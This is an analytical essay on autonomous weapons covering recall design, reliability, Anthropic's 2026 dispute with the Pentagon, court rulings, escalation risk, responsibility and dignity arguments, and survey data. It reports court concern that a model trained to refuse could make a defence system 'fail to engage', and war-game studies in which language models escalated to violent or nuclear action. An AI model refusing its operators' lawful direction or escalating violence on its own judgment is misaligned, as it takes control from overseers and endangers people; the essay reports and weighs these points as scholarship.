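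Recall prevents a wrong engagement only if people discover the mistake early enough and the radio link works, so the two probabilities multiply. Suppose people discover 30% of wrong engagements in time, and the link works half the time. Recall then prevents 15% of wrong engagements, and an error rate of 1% falls to 0.85%. Even a perfect link would lower it only to 0.7%, because people would not discover most of the mistakes in time.

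Designers must also decide what a missile does if it loses contact with its operators. If it destroys itself, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the link, but if it carries on, its operators can no longer call it back. Many commanders would choose to let it carry on. They would then have the least control over missiles sent against the best-defended targets, where jamming is likely to be heaviest.

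An enemy may also try to forge the recall order. Encryption makes that difficult, but crews must load the keys correctly, and missing keys have already spoiled tests of the StormBreaker glide bomb. A destruct mechanism can also malfunction and blow up a good missile. These are reasons to leave such systems out. Work gives two more, extra cost and new vulnerability, for why LOCAAS never had a data link. Range staff can end a test flight that goes wrong, as they did with an AARGM-ER, but no enemy is trying to cut the link on a test range.

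Automatic self-destruct needs no communications link. A missile can destroy itself when its search time runs out or when it reaches the edge of its search area, which prevents later mistakes and avoids leaving unexploded weapons on the ground. It doesn't prevent a wrong choice before that point, and wreckage still falls to the ground. For a loitering weapon, a shorter time limit could greatly reduce the risk of mistakes. If a Harpy met possible targets at a steady rate, cutting its search from two and a half hours to 30 minutes would remove four-fifths of its chances both to pick the wrong target and to find the right one.

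## Arguments that depend on how well the weapon performs

A missile limited to a short search of a small area can still pick the wrong ship. Critics argue that such weapons are too unreliable to choose targets and could turn a crisis into a war. Supporters answer that machines may make fewer mistakes than people, and that jamming often leaves no alternative to letting the weapon choose. Evidence about how the weapons perform could strengthen or refute any of these arguments.

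### Too unreliable to choose

The argument from unreliability runs as follows:

1. A weapon should choose its own targets only if there is good evidence that it rarely chooses wrongly.
2. For weapons that face a hidden and adaptable enemy, nobody has that evidence or could get it before a war.
3. Such weapons should therefore not choose their own targets.

The demand for evidence may seem unfair, because armed forces use many weapons without such evidence. Armies don't measure how often artillery officers shell the wrong building before putting them in charge of guns. Work's warning about unguided weapons also applies, since forbidding an autonomous missile could lead to more deaths. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* partly accepts this objection and asks testers to compare a weapon with the available alternatives, including people, for each function and setting.

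Critics can agree but reply that a comparison needs evidence too. They can add that every copy of a missile may repeat the same mistake, and that the crew of a passing freighter bear the risk without gaining anything from it. The demand for reliability therefore still applies, but as a relative standard. Before a weapon chooses targets, its owners need good evidence that it does no worse than what they would otherwise use.

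The claim that nobody could get the evidence is too broad. The CAPTOR mine attacked submarines in deep water where almost nothing else matched its target profile, so modest evidence was enough. Critics can accept such cases and still object to a missile that searches busy waters behind an untested defence. That objection does not justify banning all autonomous weapons, and it would no longer hold if the evidence improved.

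### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The American company Anthropic made this narrower argument to the Pentagon in 2026 about its own product, Claude. Claude is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions and, when connected to other tools, carry out tasks. American defence and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

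In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all such restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier on January 9, 2026. In an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all contracts for AI services within 180 days.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), objected to mass surveillance mainly because it threatens liberties that the law does not yet protect. His main objection to autonomous weapons was that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that the weapons would lack the judgment of trained troops and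 that the necessary guardrails do not exist. But he called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He also offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but said it had not accepted.

Amodei's claim concerns general-purpose models like Claude, so it has little bearing on Phalanx or on a missile whose recogniser does one narrow job. He gave no error rate and did not specify how reliable a model would need to be. A supplier knows a lot about how its product fails, although it also has a reputation to protect.

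Pentagon officials replied that they already did not permit such uses and that people remain in the loop for lethal decisions, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*. If so, the restriction would not have changed what the Pentagon was doing at the time. But the department's written policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack, and a contract would still have bound the Pentagon if its practice changed.

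The Pentagon's main reply was about authority. Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, holds that a company may decline military business but cannot embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. In a democracy, there is a good case for leaving such decisions to elected governments, but doing so does not make the models more reliable, and a lawful use can still be unwise. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, also called Amodei a liar with a "God complex" (Fortune, *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026).

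Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused, and pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger while the second treated it as essential. Anthropic complained that the Pentagon's latest contract wording had made "virtually no progress" on its concerns, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

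About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, and on March 3 he formally designated it a supply chain risk. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

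The Washington Post reported in February that, during the negotiations, Michael had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a hypothetical intercontinental missile heading for the United States. An unnamed official claimed Amodei had answered that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic denied this and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. Michael later said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for any exception to their two restrictions.

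If Michael's account is right, he found a flaw in the proposed arrangement, because a phone call would be absurd during a missile attack. But his example concerned defence against a warhead, where a wrong engagement is unlikely to kill a bystander, so it gives little support for letting a missile choose which ship to attack.

### What the courts decided

The Pentagon made its own reliability argument in a risk memo of March 2, in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin, in California, found no evidence that it could. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what the military asks it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic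 for its public criticism, and that Hegseth's designation broke the law he had relied on. She also noted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, sided with the Pentagon on September 25 in a separate case under a different supply chain law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the 2–1 majority that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress wrote the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

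The two courts' views of the technology are compatible, since a company that cannot alter a model after delivery can still train the next one to refuse certain tasks. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it and could look for such refusals, but a refusal that happens only in unusual situations is as hard to find as any other rare failure. Anthropic's fear of wrong engagements and the Pentagon's fear of missed ones were therefore both reasonable worries about reliability.

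On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would discourage AI companies from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On November 18, the administration opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request was still pending in late November.

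The Pentagon planned to switch its classified work to other companies' models without waiting for the courts (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). One supplier, OpenAI, said in July that its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to be used "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon has accepted a limit from OpenAI much like the one it rejected from Anthropic, although the exact terms may differ.

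### Fewer errors than people make

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin gave the best-known argument on the other side in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Soldiers harm civilians partly because they are afraid, exhausted or angry. A machine has none of these feelings, and because it does not need to protect itself, it can hold its fire until it is surer of its target. Arkin concludes that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than people do in narrowly defined situations, which would give armed forces a moral reason to use them.

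Arkin has good evidence of human failings. He cites a US military survey of troops in Iraq, published in 2006, in which about one in ten reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Fewer than half agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. Fear also seems to have contributed to the Vincennes crew's mistake.

But much of this evidence concerns frightened or angry people close to the enemy. An officer who selects a ship for a missile may be hundreds of kilometres away and have hours to think, so a machine's freedom from panic is less of an advantage. Haste and overwork can still affect that officer, as they apparently affected the staff who prepared the strike on the school at Minab.

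A machine that feels no fear can still be inaccurate. Its software can fail in snow or when it views a target from an unfamiliar angle, where a calm person would do well. People also sometimes refuse unlawful orders out of compassion, which a machine does not have. Arkin's remedy is an "ethical governor", software that blocks any attack that would break the rules. A governor could reliably enforce a ban on attacks inside a marked zone. But to protect a freighter, it would first have to recognise the freighter, and the missile's software may already have failed to do that.

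In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government made a broader case for the humanitarian benefits of these technologies. Some of the paper's examples, such as software that warns commanders about nearby civilians, would help a person choose targets better but give no reason to let the weapon choose them.

### What a fair comparison would measure

To show that a machine makes fewer errors than experienced officers, testers would have to give both the same scenes, sensor data and time. The officers should also have recognition software, because that is the alternative an armed force would use. Many of the scenes should contain no lawful target, and a red team should alter some scenes to deceive both the machine and the officers. Testers would also need to count missed and wrong engagements separately, so that a machine does not appear careful merely because it rarely attacks.

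Such a comparison takes many trials. Suppose officers choose wrongly 2% of the time and the machine 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the testers need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

trials of each. (The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.) Nobody could afford that many live shots, but recorded sensor data would make the experiment feasible for the choice of target alone. The result would hold only for conditions like those recorded.

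A 2024 report directly compared soldiers with Project Maven's software and said the soldiers recognised tanks better, but it is too old to settle what today's software can do. The public test record for missiles contains no direct comparison of this kind.

A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee less harm, because an armed force might attack more often. If it makes 100 attacks with a 2% error rate, it hits about two wrong targets. If cheap autonomous weapons cut the rate to 1% but lead commanders to make 300 attacks, it hits about three. Supporters can reply that commanders control how often they attack, and that more attacks might end a war sooner. Either could be true, but each needs its own evidence.

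Arkin's argument therefore works only where a comparison has shown that the machine performs better than humans. If a comparison showed this for a particular missile in the open sea, a critic who objected only to unreliability would have to accept the missile there.

### When jamming and speed leave no choice

According to the argument from necessity, a weapon that waits for a person to decide will fail, because a capable enemy will jam the radio link or leave too little time for the decision. Rivals are building weapons that do not wait, and a state that does not build them may lose a war.

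The war in Ukraine strongly supports the claim about jamming. A missile that loses its link has to fly, navigate and evade interceptors on its own, but whether it also has to choose a target depends on what its owners want to hit. The table is based on the assumption that a missile that has lost its link may strike only a target that a person has already picked, and must otherwise break off its attack.

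| Target | What the rule costs the attacker |
|---|---|
| Building at a known position | Nothing |
| Particular ship, seen recently | Attacks in which the missile cannot clearly recognise that ship |
| Ships in a known group | Little, if officers assign a ship to each missile and the missiles can tell the ships apart |
| Mobile launchers or radars that nobody has located | Nearly all attacks |

A navy may be able to afford the rule when attacking the recently seen ship. In the earlier salvo example, each missile had about a 62% chance of success, and a navy needed four for a 95% chance of at least one hit. If breaking off more often cut each missile's chance to 50%, the navy would need five. At LRASM's price, the fifth missile would add $3.24 million to each attack. A rich navy could pay that, but a small one with few missiles might not be able to.

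The argument is much stronger for launchers that nobody has located. A launcher can fire and drive away before a person has seen it, so a weapon already patrolling the area may be the only one able to strike in time. If the launcher is firing at a city, delay also kills people. But an attack can still be too dangerous to make even when only an autonomous weapon could carry it out. The Pentagon wanted LOCAAS for this job but rejected it because of the risk that it would attack the wrong targets.

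Lack of time mainly supports automatic defence, because attackers usually choose when to launch.

### Rivals that will not wait

Hegseth takes the argument about rivals furthest in his January strategy. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI does not behave as its users intend. He wanted the military to have the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and he listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove. A new board can waive any requirement not set by statute.

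He was writing about military AI in general, and the trade may be sensible for software that drafts reports. It is harder to defend for software that chooses targets, because 30 days leaves almost no time to find rare failures. An unreliable weapon can miss the enemy or strike an ally, so it may not provide the advantage that justified the hurry. A rival's autonomous drones are a reason to build defences against them, but do not show that copying them is the best response.

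The race can also continue when two states would both prefer that neither fielded these weapons. If each fears being the only one without them, both will field them and end up worse off than if they had held back. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* describes this as a security dilemma, in which one state's preparations make others feel less safe, so they arm too. The danger is greatest when attack seems to have the advantage over defence, and when outsiders cannot tell whether a weapon is for attack or defence. Missiles built to get past defences often meet both conditions. The paper holds that states have a duty to develop AI-enabled weapons in ways that do not push others into fielding theirs without proper tests.

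Supporters of faster development can reply that one state's restraint is useless unless it can check that others are restrained too. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain why checking is difficult. Under a 1987 nuclear treaty, inspectors distinguished the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons that the warheads gave off. No instrument can show whether a missile's software will choose its own target, and an update could change whether it does after the inspectors left. This difficulty is a good reason not to rely on a rival's promise alone, but it does not make an untested weapon safer to use.

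### Crises that move too fast

The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that autonomous weapons could make wars start more easily and spread faster. Such weapons can act before people have time to intervene. When two enemies' systems meet, they may react to each other in ways that neither side could have tested, because it lacks access to the other's software. A small clash or a false alarm could then grow into a battle before anyone understood what was happening. A government that feared a sudden attack on its forces would also have a reason to strike first.

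*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* adds that an enemy may not know whether a person intended what a machine did, and may assume the worst. This problem is greater when a missile is out of contact. If the missile sinks a neutral ship, those who launched it may be unable to offer a convincing explanation because they don't know what happened.

Michael Horowitz, who later co-led the aircraft-recognition experiments on automation bias, took a more mixed view in *When Speed Kills* (2019). He accepted that faster weapons could tempt states to strike first, but argued that commanders want to keep control of their forces and so have a strong reason not to field weapons they cannot trust. Hegseth's instruction to accept "imperfect alignment" suggests that competition can weaken that reason, at least for some kinds of military AI.

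The evidence comes mostly from games. In a war game with expert players that RAND published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common. Twelve newer models behaved similarly in a 2025 study.

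These games show that automated escalation could happen, but not how likely it is. The language models were making decisions that belong to governments, which is very different from recognising a ship, so the results matter more for AI that advises headquarters than for a missile's seeker.

### Penetration and the fear of a first strike

Supporters of missiles built to get past defences argue that they keep the peace. Nuclear deterrence depends on the belief that a country could strike back even after a surprise attack. Suppose a country expects 60 of its warheads to survive such an attack. If the enemy's defence stops 80% of them, 12 arrive, and the enemy may hope to stop even more. If the missiles are better at getting through and the defence stops only 30%, 42 arrive, and the enemy has much less reason to risk an attack. Russia uses this argument to present its newest nuclear weapons as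 a response to American missile defence.

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with the same worry by limiting missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002. New START, which limited the warheads the United States and Russia could deploy, expired in February 2026. With neither treaty in force, each side has more reason to rely on missiles that can get past defences.

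A missile that can get through a defence to retaliate can also be used to attack first. How worrying this is depends largely on what the missile can hit. Missiles must get through defences to retaliate against fixed targets, but people can choose those targets years ahead. A weapon that hunts for mobile missile launchers by itself threatens the forces the other side would need to strike back, which gives that side a reason to fire before it loses them. Nuclear deterrence is therefore a reason for making missiles better at getting through defences, but also for not letting them find and choose launchers on their own.

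Conventional deterrence is less clear-cut. A small country might discourage an invasion with missiles that can find and sink a moving fleet after jamming has cut their communication links. Those missiles may need to choose which ships to hit, yet they pose little threat to the invader's nuclear forces.

Some radars that guide a country's defences also warn it of nuclear attack. If a conventional weapon searching for air defences destroyed one, the country might think that a nuclear strike was about to follow. Excluding the signals of warning radars from the weapon's target profile would reduce that risk, provided that the attacker knew those signals and the weapon could distinguish them from those of other radars.

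### Human control of nuclear use

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. On November 16, 2024, President Biden and President Xi of China affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification.

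In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. The draft would therefore let software help select targets as long as a person ordered the launch.

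The 2022 American promise is broader than the joint statement because it also covers informing the president, such as by judging whether a warning of attack is real. Neither covers a conventional missile that destroys a warning radar by mistake, though this could leave a president with less information when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

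## Objections that would stand even if the weapon never erred

Suppose long and fair trials proved that an autonomous weapon made fewer wrong engagements than any soldier, even against an enemy trying to fool it. No such weapon exists, but imagining one separates objections to today's technology from objections to machine targeting itself. Objections based on unreliability would fail, and Arkin's claim that machines can err less than people would be true. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a philosophy blog post, reports a complaint by the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser that most objections depend on shortcomings that engineers might one day fix.

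Two well-known objections might still apply to a weapon that never erred. One is that nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. The other is that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity, even when the target is lawful.

### Sparrow's responsibility argument

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not mistaken them for anything else. It attacks for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial here. His argument runs as follows:

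1. An armed force may use a weapon only if it is fair to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It is unfair to blame the programmers, because a truly autonomous machine learns and makes choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. It is unfair to blame the commander, because orders influence such a machine but do not determine what it chooses.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
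5. Armed forces may therefore not use such a weapon.

Sparrow defends the first premise on grounds of respect. He argues that killing people when nobody will answer for their deaths treats them like vermin, and that their families deserve to know who killed them and why. There is also a practical reason, which is that courts cannot enforce the laws of war without someone to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that nobody is at fault in some accidents, but he objects to weapons for which it would *typically* be impossible to find anyone responsible.

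Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who make enough choices that the adults in charge don't fully control what happens, but don't understand enough to deserve punishment. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* rejects the fourth premise and argues that future military robots could deserve blame. Sparrow considers this possibility and argues that a machine capable of real suffering would be a moral person, so sending it to war would still put a person at risk. A missile's seeker is far from being able to suffer or deserve blame.

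### Who answers for a sunk freighter

The aircraft in Sparrow's example has goals of its own, whereas a missile's software compares what it senses with a target profile. Sparrow accepts that a weapon that is merely unpredictable resembles long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the fire takes responsibility for shells that stray. He puts existing autonomous weapons in that group, so his argument applies strictly only to a machine that nobody has built. A weapon that never erred would not bomb surrendering soldiers, as Sparrow's aircraft does, and the officer who ordered a lawful attack could answer for the resulting deaths.

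Real missiles do err, and one that sank a freighter would raise the question of who was responsible. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits machines badly because a missile cannot commit a crime. The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, fears that autonomous weapons could undermine the doctrine and shield commanders from charges. But commanders also have their own duties, including taking precautions before an attack, and they can breach these even if no subordinate commits a crime.

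A better answer appeals to negligence. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use the example of child soldiers against Sparrow. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and nobody doubts that Kony is responsible for their killings. Giving a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it is negligent, so a child's immaturity adds to the adult's guilt. By the same reasoning, a missile's unpredictability makes a commander who launches it into a busy strait more to blame. Schieman, in *The Soldier’s Share*, likewise thinks that existing moral ideas about war are enough to assign blame for wrongful killings by autonomous weapons.

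Simpson and Müller divide the blame using a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability a system ought to meet. The table applies their scheme to the freighter.

| What went wrong | Who is to blame |
|---|---|
| The government set no standard, or too low a one | Public officials |
| The missile fell short of the standard | Its engineers |
| The crew fired it outside its approved conditions | The commander |
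| Everyone did their job, and the missile still chose the freighter | Nobody, if the standard was as strict as it should have been |

The last row describes a real gap, and Simpson and Müller accept it. They compare it to a bridge that collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, when building a stronger one would have wasted money needed elsewhere. Someone may still owe compensation, just as a drug company that was right to sell a drug can owe compensation to a patient who suffers a rare side effect.

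A state can owe reparations for what its missile did even when no individual was at fault. The victims' families can then claim against the state, but this does not satisfy Sparrow's demand that a person answer for the deaths. Reparations also require the state to find out what happened, which may be impossible if the missile was out of contact. A senior officer could agree beforehand to take the blame for anything the weapon does, but punishing that officer for something they could not have prevented would be unfair in the way Sparrow describes.

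Keeping a person in the loop does not remove the difficulty of assigning responsibility. When the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, a person gave the order, but the causes included a target profile that was too broad, missing codes and a broken transmitter. Sparrow sees the same problem with pilots who rely on a display processed by AI. His argument is a good reason to record who approved a weapon, for what conditions and on what evidence, but not to ban missiles whose makers and users can still be held responsible for negligence.

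### A known failure rate and a dud shell

Some artillery shells fail to explode on landing and later kill whoever disturbs them. Suppose an army knows that 2% of its shells are duds. A commander who fires 1,000 shells can expect to leave about 20 unexploded on the ground, yet few people think this alone makes the commander a murderer. It is not obvious why firing a missile known to choose the wrong ship 1% of the time should be judged differently.

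One difference is that the army can measure its dud rate by firing shells into ordinary ground and counting the duds, whereas a missile's rate of wrong engagements depends on what an enemy is hiding. Another is that soldiers can find and clear duds, but nobody can undo the sinking of a freighter. These differences matter a great deal in practice, but the first would disappear if the missile's error rate were known, and the second concerns only how much harm each failure does.

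The one remaining difference would be that the missile selects a ship and steers into it, while a dud harms whoever happens to be near it. This changes little about responsibility, since both commanders knowingly imposed a small risk on people who had not agreed to it. If the difference matters, it is because it affects the victims' dignity.

A failure rate is not acceptable just because people know it. Simpson and Müller give an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy would reduce the deaths to 11, but only by making the risk five times as high for a million people. Another would remove the risk for half the population and halve it for everyone else, leaving ten deaths and nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble the second policy. The attacker's own soldiers would no longer be at risk,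 and civilians on the other side would face less risk than they would from human troops. They therefore require the risk to those civilians to be lower than with an all-human force and as low as technology allows.

Their conditions are reasonable, but different civilians face different risks. A missile that searches a shipping lane might spare families living beside a naval base but endanger freighter crews whom a human attacker would have recognised. Those crews would be like the million people who lose out under the first policy. More frequent attacks could also offset a lower error rate. A small known failure rate is therefore defensible only if the people who bear the risk are safer than they would otherwise be.

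### The dignity argument

Asaro separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions well enough from the moral question of whether it should make them at all. He thinks it should not, however well it performs. He holds that each time force is used, a person must consider whether taking a life is justified before anyone is killed. He compares this to a trial, where the accused would still have a right to have people hear the case and question whether the rule fits it, even if a program reached more accurate verdicts than a jury. The person deciding also needs time, training and information, he says, so pressing an approval button is not enough.

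Human Rights Watch argues that machines would kill without being able to understand or respect the value of a life, and would reduce people to data points. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, called the use of force by unmanned systems in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity", as quoted in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law blog.

Policing and trials are imperfect guides to war. Police may normally kill only to stop a serious threat, and a court examines what one person did, but soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers without a hearing and usually know nothing about them as individuals. Anyone making the dignity argument therefore has to explain what a human attacker adds. One answer is mercy. A soldier might spare a lawful target out of pity, while a weapon that followed the law perfectly would strike it. Counting wrong engagements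 would not reveal this difference, because neither sparing the target nor striking it is an error.

The dignity argument also applies to older weapons such as the anti-personnel mine, which kills whoever steps on it and cannot grasp what a life is. Most people who make the argument can accept this because they object to such mines too, and many states have renounced them under the 1997 Ottawa treaty.

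Artillery is a harder case, because a gunner who shells a wood at night understands the value of life but never considers the particular people under the trees. The same is true of someone who fires a long-range missile at coordinates. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) claims that with an autonomous weapon no person decides whom the force will be used against, but nobody decides that about the individuals in the wood either. Heyns (2017) puts the point more carefully, saying that people remain part of the wider decision but a computer determines whom the force is directed against.

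The machine therefore differs from the shell in that it sorts people, and it is hard to see why sorting should make an attack worse. If a perfect weapon entered the wood and killed only the soldiers, the woodcutters would have good reason to prefer it to the shells. Sparrow argued in a later essay, *Robots and Respect*, that autonomous weapons fail to convey the respect for the enemy that accepted weapons convey. Jenkins and Purves reply in a 2016 paper, also titled *Robots and Respect*, that this distinction is illusory. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, observe that many people find machine killing grotesque, but that critics struggle to explain why it should matter morally whether a machine or a person kills a combatant.

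A related objection concerns the reasons for acting rather than how the victim is treated. According to *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hold that using a machine could be wrong even if it judged as well as a person, because it cannot act for the right reasons. The paper disputes this, as does *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*. A natural reply is that the relevant reasons belong to the officer who launches the weapon, since a rifle has no reasons either. This reply works well when the officer has picked the target, but less well when the officer has picked only a type of target and an area.

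Suppose humans kill two civilians per 100 attacks and a perfect weapon kills none. Anyone who rejects the weapon whatever its performance must accept those two deaths so that a human, rather than a machine, decides to kill the other victims. It is more plausible that dignity is a serious reason to reject the weapon, but one that saving enough lives could outweigh. *Crimes of dispassion* argues that autonomous killing also dehumanises its users as well as its targets, because it becomes authorised routine and wears down moral restraint. If so, armed forces with a perfect weapon might kill more people lawfully but needlessly, though this prediction about their behaviour needs evidence.

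### A radar, a warship and a person

Wood and colleagues warn that an objection to one type of military AI does not always apply to another. The dignity objection depends largely on what the weapon attacks.

If a missile chooses and destroys an uncrewed radar without killing anyone, the dignity argument gives no reason to object. If technicians might be nearby, someone should judge before launch how much harm to them the attack could justify. That is a reason to restrict the missile's use rather than ban it.

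Sinking a warship may kill hundreds of its crew. Whether an autonomous missile violates their dignity depends on which version of the dignity argument is right. If the wrong lies in reducing people to data points, the missile may avoid it, because its target profile describes a hull or a radar signal rather than anyone on board. If the wrong lies in letting a process that cannot grasp what a life is decide who dies, the sailors are wronged as much as soldiers on land would be. An officer who has chosen the ship, or at least the flotilla, has made a human judgment about roughly those lives, and a much fuller one than an officer who sends a missile to find any warship in a wide area.

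Both versions apply fully to a weapon that targets individuals. A warship is a military objective by nature, but a person's status can change in a moment, for example when they surrender. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under the Red Cross guidance that Asaro describes, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and is designed to help one side against the other. A perfect weapon would by definition classify each person correctly, but no human would have judged that this individual could be killed.

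This is why many people who make the dignity argument want to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people but only restrict most others. The ICRC's treaty proposals take this approach, although they would also ban unpredictable autonomous weapons of any kind. A ban on all autonomous weapons would cover Phalanx, which is usually used against incoming missiles. In November 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others. The compromise is sensible, but it could still allow a missile to choose which ship to sink, and so kill the crew. Anyone who thinks that no machine should decide who dies needs a further reason to accept that.

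### What nine publics think

Surveys can partly check the claim that people find machine killing repugnant. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (May 2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch report an online survey that the polling company Ipsos carried out for them in January. It covered 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

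Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a seven-point scale.

| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a decision | Finds supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for air strikes |
| Advises a person during combat | Recommends evacuation routes | Suggests options for attack |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units |

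In every country, people on average favoured the non-lethal uses more and rated the system that destroys enemy units by itself lowest. That system's average rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The paper mistakenly gives the midpoint as 3.5.) Opposition was therefore weaker than campaigners might expect.

The survey also asked whether people agreed with three statements of principle, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Agreement with these statements was almost unrelated to overall support for the six uses. A one-point increase in agreement went with a 0.01-point decrease in support, while a one-point increase in the belief that AI benefits society went with a 0.45-point increase. For the autonomous lethal system alone, people who agreed more strongly with the principles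 were clearly less supportive, although belief in AI's benefits was still the better predictor. People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they feared that rivals would have it.

These results probably understate opposition to weapons sent to attack. The lethal autonomous item described a "defense system", which people may accept more readily, and it did not specify whether the "enemy units" were vehicles or troops. Each combination of lethality and autonomy had only one item, so wording differences may explain some of the gaps. The sample also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of war.

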